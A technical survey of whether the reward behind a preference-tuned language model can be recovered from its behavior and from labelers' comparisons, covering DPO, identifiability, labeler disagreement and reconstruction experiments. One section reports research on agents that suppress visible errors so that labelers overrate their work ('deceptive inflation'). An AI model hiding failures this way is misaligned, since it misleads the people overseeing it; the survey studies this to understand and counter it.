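If both methods led to the same policy, an observer would not need to know which one the developers had used. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that they do when the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, optimization is exact, and the policy that minimizes DPO's loss is one the network can represent. Shi and colleagues work out what happens when these conditions fail, assuming unlimited comparisons:

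| What the networks can represent | Which method earns more of the true penalized reward |
|---|---|
| Both the true reward and its optimal policy | Equal, and both reach the optimum |
| The true reward but not the optimal policy | Reward-model training does at least as well |
| The optimal policy but not the true reward | DPO does at least as well |
| Neither, but both networks express the same rewards | Equal |
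| Neither, and one network is more expressive | Either can win |

With limited data, reward modeling and DPO can differ even when both networks are expressive enough. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which only k of d features affect the reward of the first token. With n comparisons, the error of a reward model that exploits this sparsity shrinks roughly as k · log(d) / n. DPO's error shrinks only as d / n, because the soft value mixes the few relevant features with the many that describe the reference policy. A DPO-tuned model may therefore have a complicated implied reward even when the labelers used a simple criterion.

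*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* argues that the two methods are equivalent if and only if the optimal policy gives the preferred reply of every pair more often than the rejected one. This condition fails when the reference policy is strongly biased toward the rejected reply. The three-reply example is a counterexample to the claim. C's reward is 1.44 higher than A's, but the reference policy gives A seven times as often as C, so the optimal policy still gives A with probability 0.5 and C with probability 0.3. If labelers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, DPO's loss is smallest when the implied reward gap is also 1.44, which gives the same policy. The condition determines whether tuning makes the preferred reply the more common one, which matters to users, but it doesn't affect whether the two methods have the same optimum. *Conditional Equivalence* also argues that DPO's updates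 weaken as the implied gap grows, so training can stall, which would be another case of incomplete training.

### Several rounds of training

The earlier formula for two rounds of tuning, r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂, applies when the second round takes the first round's model as its reference. If developers instead start the second round from the first round's weights but measure the penalty from the original reference policy, the exact optimum does not depend on the first reward.

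Suppose the first round's reward scores a cautious reply 2 points higher than a direct one, and the second round's reward scores the direct reply 1 point higher. With β = 1 in both rounds, the final log ratios favor the cautious reply by 1 if the second round's penalty is measured against the first round's model, and the direct reply by 1 if it is measured against the original model. If the developers stop the second round early, the result can fall anywhere between these, and how much of the first reward remains can vary from reply to reply.

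Rounds may also cover different prompts. If the last round rewards only correct answers to mathematics problems, its weight updates will also change how the model answers medical questions. The inversion counts this change as reward, even though no reward in that round scored the medical answers.

### Training without a penalty

Without a KL penalty, behavior identifies little beyond which replies have the highest reward. Skalse and colleagues describe the remaining ambiguity in their Theorem 3.2. An optimal policy that takes every optimal action with some probability determines the reward only up to optimality-preserving transformations. For text without discounting, these transformations work as follows. Choose any number Ψ for each unfinished reply, with zero at the end, and then choose any token rewards that satisfy

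r(s, a) + Ψ(s′) = Ψ(s) if the token is optimal

r(s, a) + Ψ(s′) < Ψ(s) if it is not

Here Ψ is the value of the best continuation. The probabilities determine exactly how far each token falls short if there is a penalty, but otherwise any positive shortfall is possible. In the earlier count with n states and k actions, the penalized policy left n numbers free. If each state has a single best action, the unpenalized policy leaves all n · k numbers free, subject only to inequalities.

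If a model always replies "Sure, briefly", for example, the replies "Sorry" and "Sure, at length" could each be worse by 0.01 or by 1,000. We can conclude that they are worse at all only under the theorem's condition about optimal actions. Without that condition, training could have settled on one of several equally good replies. A reward of zero for everything would also fit, because every policy is optimal for it.

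A weak penalty restores identification in theory but hardly in practice. At β = 0.01, a reply with the same reference probability as the best one but a reward 1 lower should be about 10⁴³ times rarer, so it will not appear in samples. Training is also unlikely to push its probability that low, because in the simple gradient calculation a reply's logit moves in proportion to its current probability, so it almost stops moving once the reply is rare. Even with published weights, the log ratios of such replies would mostly reflect how far training got.

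### Any reward fits if the planner is unknown

All these errors come from being wrong about how the reward led to the policy. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) consider an observer who knows the policy exactly but knows nothing about how the reward led to it. They had humans in mind, who depart from rationality in systematic ways. They define a planner as a function from rewards to policies, so a planner contains all of an agent's competence and biases. The observer has to split the policy into a planner and a reward.

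Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner maps that reward to that policy. The proof requires only a planner that returns the observed policy whatever the reward is. Behavior alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. Observing the agent in more environments can resolve other ambiguities, but not necessarily this one, because the planner may be irrational there too.

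A preference for simple explanations seems a natural way out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward together, and show that three useless explanations are about as short as any can be:

- The planner ignores the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else.
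- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else.

Applying a planner to a reward computes the policy they explain, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Given the policy, a few more lines of code can construct any of the three. If a sensible planner and reward explain the behavior, reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back before acting gives the same behavior and adds almost no length. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish an agent that wants something from one that hates it and always fails to avoid it.

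Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, rather than prove, that a sensible explanation is longer than the useless ones, partly because an account of human bias needs so much detail. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could make any chosen explanation short. The sign reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about likely rewards or about what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone cannot supply.

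### How far knowledge of the training helps

A tuned language model is arguably an easier case than a person, because developers wrote the program that turned the reward into the policy. For the training reward, that program is the planner. Knowing that the planner increases reward is enough to exclude the sign reversal and the planner that ignores rewards. If the planner is fixed in advance, simplicity also becomes a more useful criterion, because the observer compares only rewards and can't shorten an explanation by changing the planner.

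Swamy and colleagues report that the most capable models described in publications from 2023 and 2024 were almost always trained in two stages, a reward model followed by reinforcement learning. They add that the later reasoning models o1, from OpenAI, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also learned from rewards on their own outputs. Newer models have since replaced these, and a description this general would leave most of the planner unknown to outsiders anyway. An observer also needs to know the reference policy for each round, the stopping point, the sampling temperature and something about what the network can represent. In the examples above, a mistake about any one of these was enough to reverse the order of two replies.

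An observer can detect some of these errors. Suppose two models were tuned with different values of β, and the observer samples both at the same unknown temperature. The gaps in their log ratios will usually fail the proportionality test described earlier, because the bonus for replies that the reference policy favored adds the same amount to both models' log ratios. The developers can detect errors more reliably, because they have the training reward and can compare it directly with the implied one.

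Knowing this planner helps identify only the training reward. Identifying the labelers' utility requires knowing a second planner, which links what people valued to what they marked. If the network represents a goal internally, the planner for that goal is the network's own computation, which nobody wrote.

### Which mistakes the inference tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how accurate an assumed planner has to be, and study three standard planners. An optimal agent maximizes expected reward. A maximum causal entropy agent also receives a bonus for randomness, as in the soft value formulas with a uniform reference policy. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, the log-odds of two actions are proportional to the difference in their value, assuming optimal choices afterward. The table lists every mistake that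 each assumption tolerates under two standards of success.

| Assumed planner | Tolerated if the recovered reward has to rank all policies correctly | Tolerated if it only has to have the right optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on randomness | A wider set with no simple description |
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong temperature | Any planner that gives every action some probability and makes the optimal ones the most likely |

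The planners that tolerate a wrong temperature have no reference policy, so this result is consistent with the example in which A and B swapped places. If the reference policy is uniform and each reply is a single token, the bonus term in the temperature formula is zero, and sampling at another temperature only rescales the reward. Preference tuning starts from a policy that is far from uniform, so the result doesn't carry over.

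None of the three planners tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even under the looser standard, except in trivial environments where the discount factor has no effect. Skalse and Abate prove that, however small the mistake, the error can exceed any value below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that two rewards are nearly unrelated. This is because potential shaping can add enormous rewards that cancel out at one discount factor but not at another. For example, a potential of 1,000 changes no behavior at a discount factor of 0.9 but leaves 10 units uncancelled at 0.89. Many very different rewards therefore lead to the same observed policy, and no single answer can be close to all of them.

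This matters little for single replies but more for conversations, where the observer can be wrong about both the transitions and the discounting. These results are also worst-case, so an observer with good reason to believe that no step earned an enormous reward can do better than the bound.

Errors in the policy itself can be just as damaging. Skalse and Abate prove that if the planner is continuous, meaning that small changes in reward cause small changes in the policy, an arbitrarily small error in the policy can lead to the largest possible error in the reward. The proof uses rewards close to zero, because a tiny reward and its negative lead to almost the same behavior. Skalse and Abate consider such rewards unlikely and suggest excluding them by setting a minimum size.

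An observer can likewise bound the error in the reward gap between two whole replies. If their log-odds are off by at most e, the reward gap is off by at most β · e, so if the computed gap is larger than that, the two replies are in the right order. In the three-reply example at temperature 0.5, the largest error is 0.92. C's computed lead over B is larger than this, at 1.50, so it can be trusted, while A's false lead over B is only 0.58.

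## What the reward says about the people who gave the preferences

An observer who recovers the training reward exactly must still infer from it what the labelers valued, because developers fitted the reward to many labelers' choices. This second inference depends on assumptions about people that can't be checked from the reward alone.

### Two groups of labelers

Suppose 60 percent of labelers favor reply A over reply B by 2 units of utility, and the other 40 percent favor B by 4. Each labeler chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities, so the first group picks A 88.1 percent of the time and the second group 1.8 percent. In the pooled data, A wins 53.6 percent of comparisons, so its fitted reward is higher than B's by ln(0.536 / 0.464) ≈ 0.14. But A's average utility is 0.4 lower than B's, since 0.6 · 2 − 0.4 · 4 = −0.4.

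Strong preferences count for too little because choice probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. A labeler who favors B by 2 already picks it 88 percent of the time, and doubling the preference adds only ten percentage points. If the second group favored B by 40 instead of 4, labelers would still pick A in 52.8 percent of comparisons. According to *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), if the differences between replies are normally distributed, the fitted reward is proportional to a weighted average of the labelers' utilities. Each labeler's weight is the variance of their choices, so the labelers with the strongest preferences count least.

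The pooled comparisons fit many other populations equally well:

| Labelers | How often A wins | Fitted lead of A | Average utility lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% favor A by 2, 40% favor B by 4 | 53.6% | 0.14 | −0.40 |
| All favor A by 0.143 | 53.6% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Half favor A by 4, half favor B by 2.32 | 53.6% | 0.14 | 0.84 |

### Why more comparisons do not help

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say the fitted reward describes a "mythical user". They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a user picks x over y with probability σ(k · (u(x) − u(y))), where k measures how consistently people choose. They prove that when each user supplies one comparison, no training method can reliably find the reply with the highest average utility, even with unlimited users.

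Their proof uses a small minority with one strong preference. Take k = 5, and let about 2.5 percent of users value one special reply at 1 and every other reply at 0. The remaining users value the special reply at 0 and every other reply at 0.01. With these numbers every reply wins half its comparisons against every other. The special reply has 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but the data are coin flips and contain no clue to which reply it is. In general the best possible method can fall short of the highest average utility by a factor of

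(k / 2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is about 2.5 for k = 5 and 5 for k = 10. If each user makes several comparisons, an elaborate method might use the pattern within one person's answers to find the special reply. Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to reward-model training and DPO, which ignore that pattern.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this best possible factor. The method looks for a policy whose replies are preferred at least half the time over those of any other policy close to the reference, without fitting a reward. An observer could still compute an implied reward from the result. For the version with a KL penalty, this reward would equal the margin by which a reply beats the tuned model's own replies, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so it would depend on the tuned model as well as on the labelers.

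### Information that would reveal the average

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, also prove that anonymous comparisons do not determine the ranking by average utility. One way to determine that ranking is to show each pair to a panel with a member of every type of labeler and keep only the unanimous verdicts. In the two-group example, a representative panel has three members from the first group and two from the second. The odds of a unanimous vote for A against a unanimous vote for B are e^(3 · 2 − 2 · 4) = e^(−2). Dividing the exponent by five, the panel's size, gives −0.4, which is the average utility gap.

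The method discards nearly all the data, because in this example only about one panel in 540 is unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the optimum has to discard every split vote. They suggest fitting a separate reward for each type and averaging them, which uses all the data but requires knowing who belongs to which type. In a test with three artificial types that preferred long, short and medium-length text, rewards fitted to anonymous comparisons agreed with the true average on 89.6 percent of pairs, compared with 93.9 percent for rewards fitted to unanimous verdicts.

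Aouad and colleagues use no information about who made each choice. They assume that utilities vary symmetrically around their average, so labelers whose preference for A over B is a given amount above the average are as common as those the same amount below it. Opposite deviations then cancel, and the reply with the higher average utility wins more than half of its comparisons. The two-group example violates this assumption because 60 percent of labelers have a utility gap 2.4 above the average and 40 percent have one 3.6 below it. If the groups were equal in size, the average gap would be −1, with one group 3 above it and the other 3 below. A would then have the lower average utility and win 44.9 percent of the time.

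Even then the ordinary fit would put B ahead by only 0.20 instead of 1. This shrinkage depends on how much labelers disagree about each pair, so a single reward function fitted to many pairs can put some of them in the wrong order. The sign estimator ignores the size of each majority. It chooses the reward function that most often gives the higher score to the reply the labeler picked. Given unlimited data and symmetry, the result ranks replies by average utility. If utility is a weighted sum of features, the estimator recovers the average weights except for their overall scale.

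Aouad and colleagues tested it on 200 simulated people, each a language model prompted with a real person's survey answers. The angle between the estimated and true average weights fell from 63 to 41 degrees, and the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 12 to 8 percent. These improvements suggest some robustness, since the simulated people did not exactly satisfy the symmetry assumption, but 41 degrees is still a large error.

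### The replies that labelers saw side by side

When labelers disagree, the fitted reward also depends on which replies the developers chose to compare. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO's implied reward ranks replies by their Borda count, the share of comparisons a reply wins against the alternatives in the data. One of their examples has two equally common types of labeler:

| Reply | Utility for the first type | Utility for the second type | Average |
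|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Q | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Reply P wins 49.8 percent of its comparisons with reply Q, but does better than Q against a third reply, R. If R makes up 2 percent of the compared replies, and P and Q share the rest equally, Q gets the higher reward. If R makes up 4 percent, P gets the higher reward. People's preferences are the same in both cases, and unlimited data would not remove the effect.

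To see how common this is, Shirali and colleagues estimated the utilities of different political groups from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. For 20 percent of the questions, changing how often each answer served as an alternative could change the Borda ranking. The training reward for a pair of replies therefore partly reflects which other replies the developers sampled.

A related problem arises when labelers choose among three or more replies. The logit formula implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on offer. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, illustrate why choices between texts violate this. Suppose half of a population prefers dogs and half prefers cats, and people choose among "dog", "cat" and "feline". The cat lovers should split their votes between "cat" and "feline", leaving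 "dog" with half. But a logit model that gives "dog" and "cat" equal rewards when they are the only options, and gives "feline" the same reward as "cat", predicts a third for each.

Fitting such a model to real choices produces the opposite error. Suppose 60 percent of labelers prefer one kind of reply and 40 percent prefer another, and each list contains two replies of the more popular kind and one of the other. The two popular replies get 30 percent of the votes each and the third reply gets 40 percent, so the third reply's fitted reward is higher by ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29. If labelers instead compared one reply of each kind, the more popular kind's fitted reward would be higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

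Xu and colleagues reproduced the effect with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to a single question. GPT-4 acted as the labelers and picked a GPT-4 answer about 70 percent of the time. A reward model fitted to pairs learned this preference, but one fitted to lists of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers learned the reverse. Its accuracy on new pairs fell below 50 percent. Collecting only pairs prevents this failure in reward-model training and DPO. A choice model that accounts for different types of labeler would also handle the lists correctly, but Xu and colleagues leave a better algorithm to future work.

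### An unknown link between utility and choice

Even if all labelers had the same utilities, the utilities inferred from their comparisons would depend on the link, the function that turns a utility difference into a choice probability. Suppose reply A beats reply B 75 percent of the time, and B beats reply C 75 percent of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, each utility gap is 1.10, so the gap from A to C is 2.20 and A should beat C 90 percent of the time. A link based on normally distributed noise predicts 91 percent, and one based on the Cauchy distribution, which produces far more extreme values, predicts 85 percent. Comparisons of one pair can't distinguish these links, but comparisons among three replies can test them because the gap from A to C must equal the sum of the other two.

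Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, uses this additivity to avoid assuming a known link. He assumes only that the same link applies to every pair and that the probability of preferring a reply never falls as its reward rises relative to the other's. The choice data then depend on two replies only through the difference in their rewards. The optimal policy's log ratios determine this difference up to the factor β, so a method can search for the policy and the link together. If prompts have at least three replies with a rich enough range of reward differences, the data identify the reward up to a constant for each prompt and one positive factor overall.

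Because the factor is unknown, comparisons no longer fix the unit of reward, so an observer could not infer β from labelers' choice rates as in the earlier example. Training is still possible because Kallus limits the average divergence from the reference policy instead of choosing β. In a simulation with ten possible replies and 1,000 comparisons, DPO's average reward fell as the true link moved away from the logistic form. His best method, which estimates the link by regression, did better than DPO at every setting.

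Allowing any link function does not solve the problem of disagreement among labelers. In the two-group example, average utility favors B by 0.4, but A wins 53.6 percent of comparisons. For another pair, every labeler might favor the second reply by 0.4, and the first would then win 40 percent. Since the average gap is the same for both pairs, no function of that gap can give both win rates.

### Labelers who see only part of what happened

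A labeler who judges an AI agent's work often sees only a log or a final message and has to guess the rest. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) assume that the labeler forms beliefs about what happened and compares expected utilities under those beliefs. Standard training then recovers how good the work looks to the labeler. If a given course of events always produces the same observation, unlimited comparisons determine this apparent utility up to a constant.

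Suppose an agent can skip an installation (utility 0), fail with a visible error (−5), or fail and suppress the error message (−6). Skipping the installation and suppressing the error both leave the log blank. A labeler who thinks a blank log means a hidden failure 10 percent of the time values a blank log at 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · (−6) = −0.6. The fitted reward therefore puts hidden failure 4.4 above visible failure, although the labeler considers it 1 worse.

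Lang and colleagues prove that if apparent and true utility have different best policies, tuning on apparent utility produces at least one of two faults. The first, deceptive inflation, is that the policy increases how much labelers overestimate its work. The second is that the policy lowers true utility to keep labelers from underestimating its work, for example by filling the log with details that nobody wants.

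Lang and colleagues propose modeling the labelers' beliefs and using that model to infer the true utility from their feedback. This can leave part of the utility undetermined. If nothing else separates skipping from hiding as explanations of a blank log, the feedback fixes only the weighted average of their utilities. Utilities of 0 for skipping and −6 for hiding give −0.6, but so do −1 and +3, and the second pair would encourage hiding. In four small tests with a simulated labeler, standard training never found the best policy, while training that took the labeler's beliefs into account found it three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck. The method would be harder to apply to people, because their beliefs differ and they do not form a belief about every state of a computer. Another option is to give some labelers a full view, at greater cost.

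### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Most methods assume that labelers add up the rewards in what they see. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that people instead judge regret, the amount by which decisions fall short of the best available ones. They compare a clip of a car speeding toward a wall with a clip of a car that avoids a crash by scraping the wall. If the first clip ends before the impact, it has the higher accumulated reward, but most people would probably prefer the driving in the second.

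In an experiment with a delivery game on a grid, regret predicted people's choices better than accumulated reward did. Unlimited comparisons based on regret also always identify the optimal policies, which comparisons based on accumulated reward can fail to do. Suppose a gamble has equal chances of winning some amount or losing 10. A labeler who reliably prefers the larger accumulated reward ranks winning above abstaining and abstaining above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so those rankings do not show whether the gamble is worth taking. A labeler who judges regret would approve of the gamble only when the prize is 11.

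The two accounts agree when the labeler compares two complete replies to one prompt and nothing follows, but they differ when the conversation continues. Suppose asking a clarifying question has a reward of 0 but allows an answer with a reward of 3 in the next turn, while answering at once has a reward of 1 and ends the conversation. A labeler who counts only the current turn's reward favors answering at once by 1, while one who judges by regret favors asking by 2.

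*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) shows that in the second case the fitted score is the optimal advantage, which already includes the value of later turns. If developers tune each reply separately, as they often do, maximizing this score leads to the right decision. If they add it up over whole conversations, an exact advantage function still has the same optimal policies. Under regret, asking scores 0, the good answer that follows scores 0, and answering at once scores −2. But comparisons within a turn do not determine the overall level of the scores. If every turn's score came out 3 lower, asking and then answering would total −6 and answering at once would total −5, so answering at once would become the better choice.

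The 2022 paper addresses the mismatch by fitting the reward through a regret-based choice model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), judging by its title, instead tries to make labelers follow the assumed model. An observer who recovers a high reward for clarifying questions cannot conclude that labelers valued the questions themselves, even if the developers scored every turn separately.

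### What the recovered reward represents

When the reward exactly fits the win rate for a pair of replies, the recovered gap between them gives that win rate. A lead of 0.14 means that the reply won 53.6 percent of its comparisons with the other. This holds whatever the labelers' reasons were, because the gap describes their choices and not their utilities. Across many replies, the gaps may only approximate the win rates, since one reward may be unable to match them all. In the example with P, Q and R, the win rates against R imply that P should beat Q 55 percent of the time, but P wins 49.8 percent. The reward is then a compromise that depends on how often each pair appeared.

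Reading the gaps as average utility requires much more. The labelers have to agree, or differ in a way the method can handle, and the link, their view of the events and their standard of judgment have to match the assumptions. Even then, average utility is not quite average benefit, because its unit comes from how consistently each person chooses. The model assigns small utility differences to a labeler who chooses carelessly, even if that person cares deeply about the outcome. Shirali and colleagues therefore regard a tuned policy as a tool for making decisions and advise against using it to represent a population's collective interests.

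Developers can investigate some of these gaps by linking comparisons made by the same person or by giving some labelers fuller information, but an outsider with only the model can't do either. In the first section's example about medicines, a recovered reward that rises with length and confidence is good evidence that labelers marked such replies as better. It doesn't show whether they enjoyed long, confident answers or wanted a correct answer and took confidence as a sign of one.

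## Experiments that reconstruct a known reward from a tuned model

Researchers can test reward recovery by tuning a model on a known reward, fitting a reconstructed reward to the model's replies, and comparing it with the known one. Three studies did this with models of 70 million to 8 billion parameters, each contrasting the tuned model's replies with those of the same model before tuning. The best reconstruction ranked about seven in eight pairs of replies the same way as the known reward, and models retrained on such reconstructions behaved much like the originals. Neither result shows that the recovered reward is the only one that fits.

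### Telling toxic text from harmless text

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tuned two small open models, Pythia 70M and Pythia 410M, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier's score as the known reward, plus a KL penalty. They then reconstructed the reward by maximum-margin fitting, which finds a reward function that separates good and bad examples as widely as possible. Their function was a weighted sum of the numbers in the untuned model's internal representation of a text, and they fitted only the weights.

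The reconstruction sorted comments into toxic and non-toxic with 84 percent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger. When tuning had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to chance, 50 percent. In those runs, most replies were about as toxic after tuning as before, so they contained almost no information about the known reward for any method to recover.

The successful results may be weak evidence about the tuned models. The examples used for the fit came from a pool of 1,500 sentences, exactly the size of the training portion of a public set of labeled comments, and Joselowitz and colleagues describe the setup as learning from "perfect demonstrations". Harmless comments from this set therefore appear to have stood in for the tuned model's replies, and toxic comments for the untuned model's. The larger model is unlikely to have supplied such clean examples itself,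 because tuning had lowered its rate of toxic output on one benchmark only from 23.7 to 22.2 percent. If this reading is right, the accuracy mainly shows that a small language model's internal representations separate toxic comments from harmless ones.

A small demonstration by Joselowitz and colleagues did use the models' own outputs. Pythia 70M completed sentences of the form "The [entity] is [adjective]", with a known reward of about 0.5 for a harmless adjective and −0.5 for a toxic one. The reconstructed reward's rank correlation with the known reward was 0.40 on Kendall's measure, where 1 means identical order. The researchers had added random noise to each reward, and if their comparison included that noise, even a perfect separation of the two groups would have scored only about 0.5.

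The main experiment aimed to recover the known reward, a classifier, but its accuracy figures measure agreement with people's labels. On 500 held-out comments, the larger model's reconstruction agreed with the known reward 72.0 percent of the time. The smaller model's failed reconstruction, which classified every comment as harmless, agreed with the known reward 64.2 percent of the time. Joselowitz and colleagues report as a success that their reconstructions predicted the labels slightly better than the known reward did, but a faithful copy would have made the same mistakes as the known reward.

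Individual examples suggest that the reconstructions did not recover the reward gaps well either. Removing an insult from one comment raised the known reward by 2.85, the reward reconstructed from the larger model by 6.47, and the reward reconstructed from the smaller model by 0.02. Rephrasing a harmless comment about deleting articles barely changed the known reward, from 5.21 to 5.28, but cut both reconstructed rewards by more than half.

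### Equally accurate rewards of different sizes

Joselowitz and colleagues saved a copy of the reconstruction after each of 60 passes of fitting. Eight of the copies for the smaller model classified comments about equally well but assigned rewards of very different sizes. Some gave large positive rewards to harmless comments, and others gave large negative rewards to toxic ones. The researchers consider this variety a strength because each copy might reflect a different human preference.

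The fitting method offers a simpler explanation. Its loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the examples do not determine where zero, the boundary between toxic and harmless, lies. This may be why the smaller model's reconstruction correctly classified 99.2 percent of the harmless test comments but only half of the toxic ones. The examples do not determine the scale either. In the loss as printed, once correctly ordered pairs outweigh the others, doubling every reward always lowers the loss, so the size of the rewards depends on how long the fitting runs and on settings such as the minimum margin, which was 5 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger. The eight copies came from one fit to one set of examples, so the differences between them are not evidence about how people differ.

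Maximum-margin fitting also has a problem with real samples, because it requires the tuned model's reply to score higher in every pair. A tuned model still gives some poor replies, and an untuned model gives some good ones. Suppose we draw one reply from each model in the earlier three-reply example, where tuning changed the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The two replies differ in 58 percent of draws. In 29 percent of those, the tuned model's reply has the lower reward, so the true reward violates the method's requirement.

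### Fitting the log ratio without knowing any probabilities

A probabilistic fit can allow for such pairs. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) again pairs a reply from the tuned model with one from the untuned model. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model, treating the tuned model's reply as the preferred one. Nobody expressed a preference between the replies, so the preference label only records which model wrote which reply.

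Bayes' rule shows what this fit estimates. Given that one of two replies came from the tuned policy and the other from the reference policy, the odds that y₁ is the tuned one are

π(y₁ | x) · π_ref(y₂ | x) / (π(y₂ | x) · π_ref(y₁ | x))

The log of these odds is the log ratio of y₁ minus the log ratio of y₂, and the fit sets it equal to the reward of y₁ minus the reward of y₂. With unlimited pairs and a flexible enough reward function, the fitted reward is therefore log(π / π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, which is the implied reward divided by β.

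In the three-reply example, the tuned model gives C and the untuned model gives A in 0.3 · 0.7 = 21 percent of draws. The reverse happens in 0.5 · 0.1 = 5 percent. The odds are 4.2 to 1, and their logarithm is 1.44, the same gap we calculated earlier from the four probabilities. The fit needs only samples, and no reply has to appear twice, because the reward function generalizes from each reply to similar ones. The result therefore also depends on which replies the function treats as similar.

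Bou and colleagues tuned six models, from Pythia 70M to Llama-3.2-1B, again against a toxicity classifier. Their reconstructed reward is a weighted sum of features, which are the reply's averaged internal representations. It has no separate term for the prompt, so it allows no prompt constants. This suits a known reward that scores only the reply, but it would be a substantive assumption about an unknown reward. The reconstruction ranked pairs more accurately for larger models.

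In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama-2-7B separately on five published reward models. For each prompt, they collected one reply from the tuned model and four from the untuned one, then trained a 98-million-parameter network to pick out the tuned model's reply. The probability that a candidate is the tuned model's reply is proportional to its probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the untuned one, so training the network this way also estimates the log of that ratio. They prove that their method identifies the reward only up to a constant that depends on the prompt.

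An observer with access to both models' probabilities can skip the fitting. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) computes log ratios directly for two base models, Llama and Gemma, and treats the result as a relative implicit reward. Tokens that both models are very unlikely to produce can have enormous log ratios. The study therefore multiplies each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, which shrinks the scores of these tokens but also changes the reward gaps. In the three-reply example, the weighted scores are −0.20 for A, 0 for B and 0.22 for C. The gap between B and C is then 1.1 times the gap between A and B, when it should be 3.3 times.

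### How closely the reconstruction follows the known reward

Beigi and colleagues compared the reconstructed reward with the known one, which is a better test than agreement with labels. For the last column of the table, the untuned model was retrained with the reconstructed reward, and GPT-4 judged its replies against those of the originally tuned model.

| Known reward model | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order | Retrained model's win rate |
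|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 48.5% |
| UltraRM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 45.8% |

The paper's introduction reports a correlation of at least 0.89 in every configuration, but some of the correlations in its results are lower. They are still high, but Beigi and colleagues do not specify whether they calculated them within each prompt or across all prompts together, and this affects what the correlations mean. Suppose one prompt has two replies with known rewards of 0 and 1, and another has two replies with known rewards of 10 and 11. A reconstruction that assigns 0 and 1 to each pair has recovered everything that can be learned from behavior, yet its Pearson correlation with the known reward across the four replies is only 0.10.

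If the published correlations were computed across prompts, the network must also have estimated the prompts' average rewards roughly correctly. It could not have learned these averages from the contrast between the two models, but it may have extrapolated them. For example, a network that scores polite replies higher on every prompt will tend to give higher averages to prompts with more polite replies. The extrapolated averages may well be correct for these five reward models, but any error in them could not be detected from the replies.

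Comparisons between replies to the same prompt avoid this difficulty. If tuning had reached the exact optimum, a perfect reconstruction would put every such pair in the right order. Beigi and colleagues ordered 84 to 88 percent of pairs correctly.

The rank correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 sets of replies to 0.89 with 50,000, but doubling the data again didn't improve it, and neither did doubling the size of the network. The remaining errors may therefore come from the tuned model, which probably stopped short of its optimum. Since Llama-2-7B has public weights, Beigi and colleagues could have computed the exact log ratios and compared them with both rewards. This would have helped separate errors in the tuning, which make the log ratios differ from the known reward, from errors in the fit, which make the reconstruction differ from the log ratios.

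### Whether a narrowing posterior means less ambiguity

Bou and colleagues used Bayesian inference to measure the remaining ambiguity instead of reporting a single best fit. This method starts from a prior distribution over the reward function's weights and updates it with data to give a posterior distribution. Their initial prior centered every weight on zero with the same spread. They divided the pairs into five rounds and used each round's posterior as the next round's prior.

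Bou and colleagues measured ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance, which falls as the distribution narrows. It fell in every round for Llama-3.2-1B. They call a steady fall "concrete evidence that non-identifiability is being reduced" and suggest that a rise would reveal conflicting data or a misspecified reward.

However, their equations guarantee a fall whatever the replies contain. They approximate the posterior with an independent normal distribution for each weight. If we define precision as 1 divided by the variance, then at the best such approximation

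new precision of weight i = old precision + α² · Σ p · (1 − p) · dᵢ²

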